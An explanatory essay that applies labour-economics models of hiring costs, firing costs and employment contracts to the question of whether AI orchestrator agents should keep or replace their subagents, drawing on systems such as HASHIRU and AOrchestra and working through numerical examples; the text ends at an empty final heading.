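# Hiring and firing costs in teams of AI agents, and what labour economics predicts about stable delegation

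## How AI agents delegate, and what economists mean by employment

A hiring cost is what an employer spends once to find, assess and start a new worker. A firing cost is what the employer spends or forfeits once when it dismisses a worker. Labour economists study how these costs affect who gets a job, how long jobs last and how much people learn in them. The same questions now arise in software, where an AI agent that directs other agents can keep its subordinates from one task to the next or discard them at will. Some designers add a charge for replacing agents to keep teams stable, as in the multi-agent system HASHIRU. Whether such a charge helps depends on what purpose a lasting working relationship serves.

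### Agents, orchestrators and subagents

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) to carry out an instruction over many steps, with tools such as a web search or a code editor. Apart from what the model learned in training, a running agent can use only the information in its context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. This window contains the instruction, the files the agent has opened, its search results and its earlier reasoning. Anything the agent learns on the job is text in this window, and it disappears when the agent stops unless a designer arranges to save it elsewhere.

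The window is finite, and an agent's answers can get worse as the window fills. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a customer support agent looking up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure and pay for text), nearly all of them irrelevant to the fault. If a second agent reads the history and passes on a summary of 50 to 100 tokens, the irrelevant detail stays out of the first agent's window.

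In the simplest form of delegation, an agent called the orchestrator splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents (subagents) and combines their results. Each subagent has its own context window.

In Anthropic's testing, systems with several agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because the agents duplicated context, exchanged messages and summarised their results for one another. The summaries also leave out details, so information can be lost at every handoff, meaning the transfer of unfinished work and of what one agent learned about it to its successor. In one experiment, the company gave four agents the roles of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer, and they spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic advises dividing a job by the context each part needs, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes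 its tests. These are a developer's own figures, and Anthropic expects the limits to shift as models improve, but an agent that takes over work from another starts at a disadvantage whatever the exact multiple.

### One migration under two arrangements

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five ways of organising agents, two of which differ in how long a subagent lasts. In the orchestrator-subagent pattern, the orchestrator starts a subagent for one bounded piece of work, and the subagent terminates once it has returned a result. In the agent teams pattern, the workers are persistent subagents, which keep running across many assignments and build up context as they go.

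Suppose a company wants to move a large codebase from one software framework to another. The codebase has many services, each with its own dependencies (the outside packages it relies on), test suite and deployment settings.

Suppose first that the orchestrator uses one-off subagents. It starts one to update the billing service's dependencies. The subagent reads the service's files, makes the changes, returns a short report and terminates. The orchestrator then starts a second subagent to change the code itself. This subagent has to read the same files again, and it has only the report to tell it about the earlier work. If the first subagent came across a test that fails at random and left this out of its report, the second has to find it again. The orchestrator then starts a third subagent to fix the remaining test failures, and that one has to read the files again too.

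With a persistent subagent, the orchestrator hands over the whole billing service. One agent updates the dependencies, changes the code, fixes the tests and validates the result, keeping the unreliable test in its context throughout. It can then take another service from a shared queue and use what it has learned about the new framework. The orchestrator collects the finished services and checks that they work together.

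Anthropic uses the migration as its example of work that suits persistent subagents, arguing that accumulated familiarity with a service improves performance. It presents this as engineering experience, without measurements. However, persistent subagents working on their own cannot easily share what they find, so two of them may edit the same file or make incompatible changes without either detecting it. With one-off subagents, the orchestrator can pass such information between them, but it becomes a bottleneck and loses some details.

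Other work gains nothing from persistent agents. When a programmer submits a change for review, an orchestrator can assign separate subagents to check it for security holes, test coverage, style and fit with the architecture. Each check has a clear output and requires no memory of earlier reviews. Anthropic recommends starting with one-off subagents for most uses and switching to another approach only where they work poorly.

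### Why firms employ people

Employers have long faced a version of this choice. A firm that needs a job done can buy it from whoever offers it, or hire someone and decide later what that person should do. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why anyone hires, and why firms exist at all, if markets can coordinate production. Economic theory held that prices direct work to where it is worth most, but Coase observed that a workman moves from one department to another because someone orders him to, not because relative prices have changed.

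Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each transaction. A firm replaces these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees, in return for pay, to obey an entrepreneur's directions "within certain limits". Forecasting is also difficult. Someone who will need help over the coming year cannot say today exactly what help, while the person supplying it may not much mind which of several jobs it turns out to be. The contract therefore sets the limits and leaves the details until later. Coase thought this mattered far more for labour than for goods, whose main features a buyer can state in advance.

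The same reasoning explains why one giant firm does not do everything. As a firm grows, each extra transaction costs more to organise inside it, and the entrepreneur makes more mistakes in assigning people to work. In Coase's account, the firm expands until an extra transaction costs as much to organise inside as it would on the open market, so the point at which employing more people stops being worthwhile depends on both costs.

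Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, modelled the choice between a sales contract, which fixes the task in advance, and an employment contract, under which the worker accepts the boss's authority over what to do. *A Theory of Authority in Bilateral Contracting* (Ambec, 2003) quotes Simon's definition, in which the worker will in general accept this authority only if the boss's choice falls within a given set of actions, the worker's "area of acceptance".

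Gibbons (2004), in *Four Formal(izable) Theories of the Firm?*, restates the model compactly. Let s be the state of the world, which nobody knows when the parties sign, and d the task. The boss's payoff is B(s, d) and the worker's is W(s, d), both before any money changes hands. A sales contract locks in the one task d₀ that gives the highest expected total of the two payoffs. Under employment the boss waits, sees s, and picks the task d(s) that maximises B alone. Employment is better for the pair when

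E[B(s, d(s)) + W(s, d(s))] > E[B(s, d₀) + W(s, d₀)],

where E stands for the average over possible states. The boss's choice is well informed but selfish. The fixed task takes both parties into account but is blind to events.

Suppose a shop will need either stocktaking or deliveries tomorrow, with equal probability. The right task is worth 10 to the owner and the wrong one 2. On the same scale, the assistant's effort is 3 for stocktaking and 4 for deliveries. The best sales contract commits the assistant to stocktaking, which is worth 6 on average and takes 3 in effort, so the joint gain is 3. Under employment the owner always orders the right task, which is worth 10 and takes 3.5 in effort on average, so the joint gain rises to 6.5.

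If deliveries cost the assistant 14 instead of 4, perhaps because of a bad back, the joint gain under employment drops to 1.5, because the owner pays the same wage either way and still orders deliveries whenever the shop needs them. The sales contract still yields 3, and the two arrangements break even when deliveries cost 11. An assistant in this position would do well to put deliveries outside the area of acceptance. Employment also loses if the choice of task hardly matters. If deliveries cost 4 but the wrong task is worth 9.5 instead of 2, a sales contract that fixes stocktaking as the task yields 6.75, against 6.5 under employment. Simon's case for employment therefore requires that fitting the task to events matters a good deal and that the two parties don't disagree too sharply about which task to choose.

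The argument so far supports giving an employer authority over a worker, but it does not require the worker to stay long, so long tenure needs a separate argument. Gibbons points out that Simon's paper does not mention specific investments, so specific human capital, meaning skill that is worth more with the present employer than elsewhere, plays no part in it.

*The Adaptation Cost Theory of the Firm and the Resource-Based View* (Wernerfelt, 2024) offers a partial definition of employment, in which an employee supplies any service in an agreed set, on the boss's order, at a price the two settled beforehand. Settling one price for a wide set of services costs more than haggling over a single service, but the parties who haggle must do so again each time the boss's needs change. If one round of haggling costs 1 and the parties discount the future by 5 per cent between one change of needs and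 the next, all the haggling costs 1/0.05 = 20 in present value. An employment contract that costs 10 to negotiate is then the better deal, provided the two forms otherwise work about equally well. If needs change so seldom that the discount between changes is 20 per cent, all the haggling costs only 5, and the employment contract is no longer worth negotiating.

Staying with one employer also brings savings. The worker learns how the employer likes things done, what the employer has had done before and where their things are, and does not have to set up travel and billing with a new client each time. But a worker who sells one service to many clients gets very good at that service. In Wernerfelt's model, employment beats the market when the savings from staying with one employer outweigh the gains from specialising, and when needs change often enough.

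Raith (2023), in *Employee or Contractor?*, disputes the usual claim that employment is better at adapting to events. An independent IT specialist will work on the client's database instead of the website if that is what the client needs today, as an employee would. But the contractor can decline or ask for more money, whereas the employee has promised to be available. Because neither side knows the other's true costs or benefits, bargaining over each job sometimes breaks down even when both would have gained from a deal. Employment avoids those breakdowns but requires a wage high enough to make the job worth keeping. This advantage disappears when many workers can do the same task, as with Uber drivers, because the firm can offer a low price for each job and expect somebody to accept. With enough workers, spot trade is better than employment.

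### Subagents as employees: a hypothesis

Using a one-off subagent resembles a spot purchase, since the task is set first and the relationship ends with the result. A persistent subagent is more like an employee, taken on for a range of work whose details are decided later. If it has already read the billing service's code, it resembles Wernerfelt's worker who knows where everything is kept.

The parallel is also incomplete. Both kinds of subagent take orders, so Simon's main criterion, authority, does not separate them. A one-off subagent does not ordinarily haggle or hold out for a better price, which removes most of the contracting costs on which Coase and Raith rely. Fresh copies of one model are about as interchangeable as workers can be, which favours spot trade in Raith's analysis. The parallel holds most clearly for the cost of starting again and the value of context already gathered.

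Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn against simply relabelling the workers in existing economic models as AI agents. There is little evidence on how AI agents behave, and small differences between agents and people can grow large when many of them interact. Several obstacles in economists' theories of the firm may also apply only to humans. People communicate slowly, they know more than they can put into words, and most of them dislike work. Designers can try to build agents that do not dislike work, but they cannot be sure what goal a trained agent is actually pursuing.

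Treating persistent subagents as employees is therefore a hypothesis, and each mechanism behind it needs separate testing. If it holds, persistent subagents should be more useful when the next job is hard to specify in advance and draws on the last one, while one-off subagents should do better when any fresh copy can work from a short brief. Anthropic's advice to developers fits this pattern, but a controlled comparison would be stronger evidence.

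### Separation rate, tenure and churn

Testing it requires a measure of stability, such as the separation rate, which is the probability that a working relationship ends in a given period. If the rate is constant, the expected length of the relationship, or expected tenure, is its inverse. Suppose an orchestrator runs ten persistent subagents on the migration and replaces two of them after each round, in which every subagent completes one service. The separation rate is 0.2 per service and expected tenure is 1/0.2 = 5 services. Individual tenures vary widely. If every subagent faces the same risk, about half are gone after three services, while about one in nine lasts beyond ten. One-off subagents have a separation rate of 1 by design.

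Churn is replacement that takes more resources than the better match is worth, so a high separation rate is not in itself a fault. Suppose that briefing a new subagent takes 30,000 tokens, and that its better fit for the work saves 4,000 tokens per service. At a separation rate of 0.2, the new subagent would stay for an average of five services and save 20,000 tokens, so the replacement loses 10,000 tokens and counts as churn. At a rate of 0.1, it would stay for an average of ten services and save 40,000 tokens, so the same replacement is worth making, with a net saving of 10,000 tokens.

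In that second case, an orchestrator that keeps the old subagent has a more stable team but is 10,000 tokens worse off. A separation rate near zero may mean that every subagent suits its job, but the rate would be just as low if the orchestrator kept poorly matched subagents, or ones whose context windows had filled with material from finished work. A charge on replacement lowers the rate in all of these cases, whether or not the replacements it prevents are churn.

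## Systems that charge an orchestrator for replacing its agents

### Hiring and firing in HASHIRU

*HASHIRU* (Pai, Shah and Patel, June 2025) describes working software that charges an orchestrator for replacing its agents. The orchestrator, called the CEO, creates, uses and deletes subagents called employees. Some employees are small models running on the user's own computer. Others run on the servers of a company such as Google, which charges for their use. Employees cannot start agents of their own, so a team has only two levels.

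The CEO has a budget and faces three prices. It pays a starting bonus once, when it sets up a local employee, and an invocation fee each time it gives that employee work. If the model runs on another company's servers, the CEO pays that company's price as an external expense. In labour-economics terms, the starting bonus is a hiring cost and the invocation fee is a wage. The CEO is supposed to replace an employee only if the benefit outweighs the costs of hiring and firing. The exact form of this rule depends on how long the successor will stay.

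The design refers to firing costs but lists no separate charge for firing. The CEO pays only if it replaces the dismissed employee, because the successor needs a starting bonus.

In the published software, firing an agent can even free up money. Pai and colleagues describe the costs of local agents as reclaimable and those of cloud-based agents as non-reclaimable. According to the CEO's instructions, firing a local employee normally returns its cost to the budget. The instructions also suggest firing a less important employee when the budget runs low.

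Suppose the budget is 100 units, the present employee takes up 60 and a rival would take up 50, so the CEO cannot keep both. It can fire the first, recover 60 and spend 50 on the rival, and it can later reverse the swap without losing anything. With a non-refundable bonus of 10 for each start, swapping and then swapping back would cost 20. So if the starting bonus is part of what the CEO gets back, it works like a deposit, which limits how many employees the CEO can keep at once but does little to stop it exchanging one for another.

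The instructions also favour stable teams directly. Before creating an employee, the CEO must check whether an existing one can do the job. It may create a new one only if none can, the task is likely to recur and the budget allows it. Another version of the instructions allows dismissal more readily, listing poor performance, long idleness and heavy use of resources as grounds. If HASHIRU's teams proved stable, these instructions alone might explain it, without the prices having any effect.

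### What the tests of HASHIRU measured

Pai and colleagues compared HASHIRU with a single model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on nine sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of questions each answered correctly and what the CEO used to answer them. Tools are programs such as a calculator or a web search.

| Questions | HASHIRU | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | Used by the CEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96 | 61 | Tools, one employee |
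| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 92 | 84 | Tools |
| JEEBench (Indian engineering entrance exam) | 80 | 68.3 | Tools |
| MMLU mathematics | 91.8 | 87.2 | Tools |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 85 | 82 | Tools |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge | 96.5 | 95 | One employee |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 | 2.5 | One employee |
| MMLU psychology | 78.7 | 78.3 | Tools, one employee |
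| MMLU law | 58.4 | 61.6 | Tools, one employee |

Only the first four differences are statistically significant, and in three of those the CEO used tools and no employees. The gains are therefore weak evidence about how to manage a team. The questions also took only about 2 to 15 seconds each on average, so an employee had little time to learn anything worth keeping.

In one further test, the CEO did use a team, creating three employees with different personalities to review papers submitted to ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference, and predict which were accepted. The predictions were right 58 per cent of the time, but there was no single-model score for comparison. In a safety test, the CEO responded safely to all 50 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, but did not delegate.

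None of this shows whether the charges make teams more stable. The evaluation covers success, time taken and the tools and agents that the CEO created. It does not report how many employees the CEO dismissed or how long employees stayed, and no run removed the charges. Pai and colleagues credit the economic model with controlling resource use. A case study shows the system staying within a budget, but a CEO can do that while constantly replacing its employees. Pai and colleagues leave calibrating the economic model to future work, along with ablation tests, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes.

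The missing experiment would be simple to set up. The same CEO could work through a series of related jobs twice under identical instructions, once with the starting bonus and once with the bonus set to zero. The experiment would have to record the separation rate, the quality of the work and the total tokens used, because the charge might lower the separation rate merely by making the CEO keep bad employees.

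### Making repeated replacement more expensive

HASHIRU's starting bonus does not depend on how often the CEO has already replaced an agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), published by Google DeepMind, suggests fees that rise when an agent re-delegates work frequently. Its framework covers both orchestrators with their own subagents and open markets where agents with different owners bid for work.

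One proposal would let the delegating agent change workers in the middle of a task, in response to either outside events or the worker's own performance. The delegator may change its requirements or cancel the task, an outside service may fail or become more expensive, more urgent work may arrive, or a security system may flag the worker as malicious. The worker may also fall behind schedule, exceed its budget, produce an intermediate result that fails a check, or stop responding.

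The delegator then has to find the cause and choose a response, which may be as simple as adjusting a setting or may involve handing part of the work to someone else or dividing up the whole task again. Tomašev and colleagues would allow automatic re-delegation when a failure is reversible, but would require the delegator to stop the work or call in a human when it is irreversible and the stakes are high. Finding the cause also helps avoid churn, because an outage that holds up one worker would hold up its replacement too.

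A system that reacts to all these events can react too often. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a task may pass back and forth between two barely qualified agents, and that a single failure may set off a cascade of reassignments, wasting resources or overwhelming the market. They suggest three possible remedies in one sentence and give no formulas, so the numbers below are illustrations.

One remedy is a cooldown period before agents can bid for the task again. This stops the task from moving back and forth between agents, but it delays the work if the only suitable agent has to wait.

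Another is to damp changes in reputation, so that one bad result moves an agent's score only a little. Suppose the new score is

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × latest result,

where a failure counts as 0 and α sets how much the latest result matters. Agent A has a score of 0.80 and agent B has 0.78, and the orchestrator always picks the higher. If α is 0.5, one failure takes A down to 0.40 and the task goes to B. One failure by B then takes it down to 0.39, and the task goes back to A. If α is 0.02, A's first failure leaves it at 0.784, still ahead of B, and only a second failure costs it the job. The price is that the orchestrator is also slower to notice when an agent really has become worse.

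The remaining remedy is a fee that rises with each switch. Suppose an orchestrator expects to gain 3 from every switch, which is an overestimate. A flat fee of 1 will never stop it from switching, while a flat fee of 4 will stop even the first switch, which may have been a good idea. A fee that starts at 1 and doubles each time allows two switches and blocks the third. However, an orchestrator that has had two bad workers in a row would face the highest fee when it had good reason to try again.

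The framework also may require an agent that defaults on a task to pay the extra cost of replacing it. If the agent won the task at auction for 10 and the next auction settles at 14, it may have to pay the difference of 4. This discourages agents from accepting work they cannot finish, but it doesn't discourage an orchestrator from replacing agents too readily. Tomašev and colleagues also want contracts to include compensation when a delegator cancels a task. This is much closer to a firing cost, since the delegator pays the agent whose task it cancels.

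Tomašev and colleagues also expect the delegator to count the overhead and wasted work of switching partway through. An orchestrator that counts both correctly already has a reason not to switch too often. An additional fee makes sense if its switching also harms others, for example by flooding a shared market with bids. Inside one company's team, where the same owner bears all the consequences, the case for a fee depends on the orchestrator making mistakes. They propose a framework and report no experiment, so it remains unknown how often orchestrators make such mistakes and whether these remedies would help.

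### Paying a penalty to leave a contract

The idea that software agents could pay to end a working relationship is much older. In the contract net protocol of 1980, an agent that had assigned a task could cancel it without payment, even after the other agent had done part of the work. This was acceptable because the agents were cooperative and did not need compensation for lost work. Later systems for self-interested agents usually made contracts binding.

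Sandholm and Lesser introduced levelled commitment contracts in a short conference paper, *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, and later studied them in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001). Such a contract sets a price for the work and a penalty for each side. Either side can leave at any time by paying its penalty to the other. Very high penalties make the contract binding, and penalties of zero make it no commitment at all.

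The two sides could instead write a contract covering every future event, but Sandholm and Lesser point out that the possible combinations of events soon become unmanageable, and that an agent may lie about an event only it can observe. With a preset penalty, each agent can judge its own situation and decide whether leaving is worth the price.

In their worked example, a buyer needs a task done and a supplier can do it. Each will later receive an outside offer. The buyer's is equally likely to be any price from 0 to 100, and the supplier's any price from 0 to 110. If they wait for these offers, the buyer expects to pay 50 and the supplier expects to earn 55. The buyer would therefore accept a binding contract only at 50 or less, and the supplier only at 55 or more, so no price suits both.

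Suppose they now agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty for leaving of 30 for the buyer and 20 for the supplier. The supplier decides first whether to leave. If it stays, the buyer will leave only if its outside offer plus the penalty of 30 is less than 52.5. This requires an offer below 22.5, which has a probability of 0.225.

The supplier, holding an outside offer of b, can work this out in advance. If it leaves, it receives b − 20. If it stays, there is a 0.225 chance that the buyer leaves, which gives the supplier b + 30, and a 0.775 chance that the contract goes ahead at 52.5. It therefore leaves when

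b − 20 > 0.225(b + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5,

which means when b is above about 87.

On average, the buyer now pays about 45.8 instead of 50, and the supplier earns about 61.7 instead of 55, even though only about 61 per cent of these contracts are completed. Both gain because each can take an unusually good outside offer as long as it compensates the other.

The case also shows how a penalty can keep a contract going for too long. If the supplier compared its outside offer only with the price plus its own penalty, it would leave for anything above 72.5. But it holds out until the offer reaches 87, because the buyer might leave first, and the supplier would then collect 30 instead of paying 20. Sandholm and Lesser prove that levelled contracts can beat binding ones despite this reluctance to leave.

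If the buyer's penalty is so high that the buyer never leaves, the supplier's penalty must be between 2.5 and about 34. The buyer would do better to wait for an outside offer if the supplier's penalty were lower, and the supplier would do better to wait for one if it were higher.

Experiments with longer series of contracts gave similar results. *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* (2000) compared agents that looked ahead with agents that did not, and self-interested agents with cooperative ones. In every setting, the best penalties were low but above zero, so levelled contracts did better than both binding contracts and contracts without commitment.

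Penalties can also rise over time, like the rising fees that Tomašev and colleagues suggest. Without such a rise, two agents may leave a contract and sign an identical one in an infinite loop. Anderson and Sandholm (1998), in *Leveled commitment contracting among myopic individually rational agents*, found that tying penalties to a global clock prevents these loops. A local clock does not guarantee this, because it restarts with each contract and so lets the agents return to a low penalty by signing again. A re-delegation fee could have the same weakness if it counted replacements separately under each new contract, so counting them per task would be safer.

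This research supports exit penalties between agents with separate interests, but it applies less directly to an orchestrator with its own subagents. In a levelled contract, the penalty goes to the party left behind, which had other options and needed a reason to sign. HASHIRU's starting bonus does not compensate anyone. A subagent that belongs to the same owner as its orchestrator normally has no outside offers and doesn't need persuading, much like the cooperative agents of 1980. Sandholm and Lesser also wanted agents to be able to leave when leaving was worthwhile, rather than to stay together for long, so their contracts may lead to more separations than binding ones.

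### A new subagent for every subtask

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to HASHIRU and builds a new subagent for each subtask. The orchestrator specifies each subagent's instruction, selected context, tools and model. The subagent returns a summary of the result, any relevant files and a record of errors. The orchestrator does none of the work itself and can only delegate again or finish with an answer. Since it never keeps a subagent, a charge for each new one would just be a charge on every delegation.

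Ruan and colleagues tested AOrchestra on three sets of tasks, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as both orchestrator and subagent. On GAIA, whose questions require web searches and work with files, it succeeded at the first attempt on 80.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 66.1 per cent for the best competing system using the same model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks, the figures were 52.9 and 34.3 per cent. On SWE-Bench-Verified, which consists of faults to repair in real software projects, they were 82.0 and 64.0 per cent.

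The advantage was smaller with other models. With DeepSeek-V3.2 subagents, AOrchestra solved 76 per cent of the software repairs, fewer than the 84 per cent solved by mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent running on the same model. AOrchestra's orchestrator still used Gemini 3 Flash in these runs, so its results did not depend on the subagents' model alone.

AOrchestra's better results on GAIA cost an average of $0.79 per task with Gemini 3 Flash, against $0.07 for a basic single agent with the same model, which answered 49.1 per cent correctly. The total does not separate the cost of briefing new subagents from that of the extra work they did. Some of the expense is avoidable, though. In a version that could choose among several models, revising the orchestrator's instructions based on earlier runs cut the average cost from $0.70 to $0.57 and raised accuracy from 72.1 to 75.2 per cent.

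In a smaller experiment on 50 GAIA tasks, Ruan and colleagues varied how much context a new subagent received. Subagents given only the instruction succeeded on 86 per cent of tasks, those also given the orchestrator's entire context on 84 per cent, and those also given a selection made by the orchestrator on 96 per cent. On this small sample, selected context produced five or six more correct answers than the other two conditions, and full context did no better than the instruction alone.

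That result weakens the case for keeping a subagent just because its context window holds a lot. It is not conclusive, because the full-context subagents inherited the orchestrator's history, whereas a persistent subagent keeps a record of its own work. Ruan and colleagues did not compare AOrchestra with persistent subagents. Their benchmarks also consist of separate tasks, while the services in the codebase migration are related.

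## How a replacement cost changes the decision to keep or replace

Charges such as HASHIRU's starting bonus bear on one decision: whether an orchestrator keeps its present subagent or replaces it. If the orchestrator knows how good each agent is and how much work remains, it should replace the subagent when

gain per task × tasks remaining > replacement cost.

Suppose the current subagent succeeds on 80 per cent of its tasks, a successor would succeed on 85 per cent, and each success is worth $2. The successor then adds an average of 0.05 × $2 = $0.10 per task. If replacement costs $1.50, recovering that cost takes 15 tasks, so replacing the subagent is worthwhile only if more than 15 tasks remain.

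The replacement cost includes the hiring cost H of the successor and any firing cost F for dismissing the current subagent. It excludes what the orchestrator spent to start the current subagent, because the orchestrator can't recover that money whether it keeps or replaces the subagent.

The cost also creates a range of inaction, in which a better agent is available but the orchestrator should not switch. With 50 tasks left, a successor has to add more than $0.03 per task to justify the $1.50 cost, so the orchestrator should ignore any candidate with a success rate of 81.5 per cent or less. With 10 tasks left, the threshold rises to 87.5 per cent, so the same cost deters replacement much more near the end of a long project than at the start.

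### Hiring and firing when conditions change

Employers face a harder version of this problem, because a worker they do not need this year may be useful again next year. Giuseppe Bertola modelled it in 1990 with a firm that moves at random between good and bad times. *Unions and Workforce Adjustment Costs* (Piccirilli, 2001) generalises the model by letting wages vary over time, and includes both a hiring cost and a firing cost. With a constant wage, the model works as follows.

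Conditions switch with probability p in each period. The firm pays each worker a wage w, spends H on every worker it hires and F on every worker it fires, and discounts the future at an interest rate r. A worker's marginal product is the revenue that one more worker adds in a period, and it falls as the firm employs more workers.

In good times, the firm hires until the last worker's value to it, meaning present and future revenue minus wages, equals the hiring cost H. In bad times, it fires until the last remaining worker's value is −F, because keeping a worker is cheaper than dismissal when the loss is smaller than the firing cost F.

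Let m₁ be the last worker's marginal product in good times and m₂ in bad times. In good times, this worker brings in m₁ − w now. Next period, the worker is again worth H if times are still good, which has a probability of 1 − p, and is worth −F if they have turned bad. Therefore

H = m₁ − w + [(1 − p)H − pF]/(1 + r).

The same reasoning for bad times gives

−F = m₂ − w + [pH − (1 − p)F]/(1 + r).

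Rearranging these two equations gives the points at which the firm stops hiring and stops firing:

m₁ = w + [(r + p)H + pF]/(1 + r)

m₂ = w − [(r + p)F + pH]/(1 + r)

Piccirilli's printed formula for good times multiplies H by 1 − p, but the model's conditions lead to r + p.

Suppose the wage is 100, hiring is free, firing costs 50, the interest rate is 5 per cent and p is 0.2. The firm then hires in good times only until the marginal product falls to about 109.5, and fires in bad times only until it rises to about 88.1. It therefore doesn't hire a worker who would bring in 105 in good times, and keeps one who brings in 95 in bad times, though the wage is 100 in both cases. The firing cost reduces hiring as well as firing because the firm may later have to pay to dismiss anyone it hires.

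Subtracting one formula from the other gives the gap between the two points:

m₁ − m₂ = (r + 2p)(H + F)/(1 + r).

In the example, this is about 21.4. The gap depends only on the sum of H and F, so a hiring cost of 50 with no firing cost would produce the same gap. A designer who only wants an orchestrator to change its team less often could charge for either hiring or firing.

Employers often leave their workforce unchanged. Elsby, Michaels and Ratner (2019) describe this inaction as a key fact about individual establishments, and one that models with such costs can reproduce.

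The gap also shrinks when conditions last longer. If p is 0.05 instead of 0.2, good and bad times each last 20 periods on average instead of 5, and the gap falls from 21.4 to about 7.1. Bertola (1991), in *Flexibility, Investment, and Growth*, attributes the firm's caution to the chance that a change will quickly reverse. A firm that had just paid to hire someone would then have to pay again to dismiss them.

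An orchestrator can face the same problem. Suppose a migration alternates between database work and interface work, with a 10 per cent chance after each task that the next is of the other kind. Each kind of work has a specialist subagent, which is worth $0.20 more per task on that work than the other specialist. A run of similar tasks lasts ten tasks on average, so a swap that costs $1.50 seems to bring in $2.

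But an orchestrator that swaps at every change pays $1.50 about once every ten tasks, or $0.15 per task. One that never swaps has the wrong specialist half the time and loses only $0.10 per task. The simple rule fails because it ignores the next change, after which the discarded specialist would have been the right one. With an interest rate of zero, the formula for the gap gives the correct threshold of 2 × 0.1 × $1.50 = $0.30 per task, and a swap saves money only if the new specialist's advantage exceeds it. This assumes that the orchestrator deletes the agent it replaces and has to pay the full cost to get a similar one back.

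### Why average employment can rise or fall

Firing costs reduce employment in good times and raise it in bad times. Which effect is larger depends on the details and can easily change, as a simple example shows.

Suppose the marginal product is 200 minus the number of workers in good times and 150 minus that number in bad times. The firm spends half its time in each state, and the wage, interest rate and p are as before.

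| | No costs | F = 50, H = 0 | F = 0, H = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal product in good times | 100 | 109.5 | 111.9 |
| Marginal product in bad times | 100 | 88.1 | 90.5 |
| Workers in good times | 100 | 90.5 | 88.1 |
| Workers in bad times | 50 | 61.9 | 59.5 |
| Average number of workers | 75 | 76.2 | 73.8 |

Both costs reduce the swing in employment from 50 workers to about 28.6, but the firing cost raises average employment slightly and the hiring cost lowers it. The averages differ because the firm pays a hiring cost at once but can put off a firing cost, and with a positive interest rate a later payment matters less. At an interest rate of zero, all three averages in this example would be 75. If H + F rose above about 117, the firm would stop hiring and firing, because the gap would exceed the difference of 50 between good and bad times.

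The result also depends on the shape of the marginal product curve. Suppose the marginal product falls with the square root of the number of workers, so the firm needs four times as many workers to halve it. Suppose also that, without costs, the firm again employs 100 workers in good times and 50 in bad times. The same firing cost of 50 lowers employment to 83.4 in good times and raises it to 64.4 in bad times. Average employment falls from 75 to 73.9 because the curve is flatter when the firm is large, so a given change in the hiring point removes more jobs.

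*Labor Turnover Costs and Average Labor Demand* (1992) finds that, for firms that know the future, whether turnover costs raise or lower average employment depends on these same factors and on how often workers quit. A firm whose workers often quit can shrink by waiting, without paying to fire anyone. When firms discount the future and some workers quit, firing costs may raise average employment even when hiring costs lower it.

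Bentolila and Bertola (1990), in *Firing Costs and Labour Demand*, put realistic numbers into a model of a single firm facing uncertain demand. They found that firing costs discourage firing more than they discourage hiring, and slightly increase average employment in the long run. They argued that high firing costs could explain some of the changes in employment in the largest European countries after the first oil shock, but only together with slower, less certain growth and fewer workers leaving voluntarily.

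### What the single firm leaves out

A firm's average employment can hold steady while its workers produce less than they could elsewhere. In the example with a firing cost of 50, a worker adds 109.5 at a firm in good times and 88.1 at a firm in bad times. Moving one worker from the second firm to the first would raise output by 21.4 in that period. Firing costs may also make starting a firm less profitable, an effect that a model of one existing firm cannot include.

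Hopenhayn and Rogerson (1993), in *Job Turnover and Policy Evaluation*, therefore built a model of an entire economy. Each firm's productivity changes at random, so some firms grow while others shrink or close. A firm that reduces its workforce pays a tax on every job it cuts. Martinez, in *Advanced Macroeconomics*, a set of lecture slides on the model, writes the tax as

τ × max(0, workers last period − workers this period),

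where τ is the tax per job. Last period's workforce therefore affects this period's decision, and each firm has a range of workforce sizes within which it makes no change even if its productivity does. In Martinez's own simulations, a higher tax widens this range. A firm that closes has to pay for its whole workforce, so the tax also keeps some unproductive firms open.

In Hopenhayn and Rogerson's model, new firms enter the economy as long as their expected profits cover the cost of setting up. Households decide how much to work, and prices adjust until firms sell what they produce. Using data on how American firms grow and shrink, they calculated that a firing tax equal to one year's wages reduces total employment by about 2.5 per cent. They also calculated that households would give up more than 2 per cent of their consumption to avoid the tax.

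*Employment Flows, Capital Mobility, and Policy Analysis* (Veracierto, 2000) extends the model by letting firms adjust their machinery and buildings as well as their workforce. Here, the same tax lowers employment by 6.62 per cent and output by 7.84 per cent in the long run, with a welfare loss equal to 3.22 per cent of consumption. The loss is 2.82 per cent when the transition is included, because an economy that abolishes the tax first has to build up more capital and more firms.

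The two estimates of lost employment differ widely, which shows how much they depend on the model. Veracierto found similar long-run effects in a version without capital, so capital explains little of the difference. A tax of one year's wages is high, but Veracierto cites earlier figures showing that manual workers with ten years of service in Italy, Norway and Spain were entitled to more than that on dismissal.

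Both models also leave out any possible benefit of firing costs, so they can only measure harm. They are still useful to a designer who wants to add a charge on replacement, because they show where the harm comes from. The charge keeps workers where they produce less, so it is justified only if it improves something else by more than that loss.

Bertola found a similar conflict between existing jobs and future growth. If investment stays constant, turnover costs may raise wages. But they also make firms less valuable, which reduces investment and slows wage growth. For most of the parameter values Bertola considered, even people who own nothing but their labour end up worse off.

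### Severance pay that a contract can cancel

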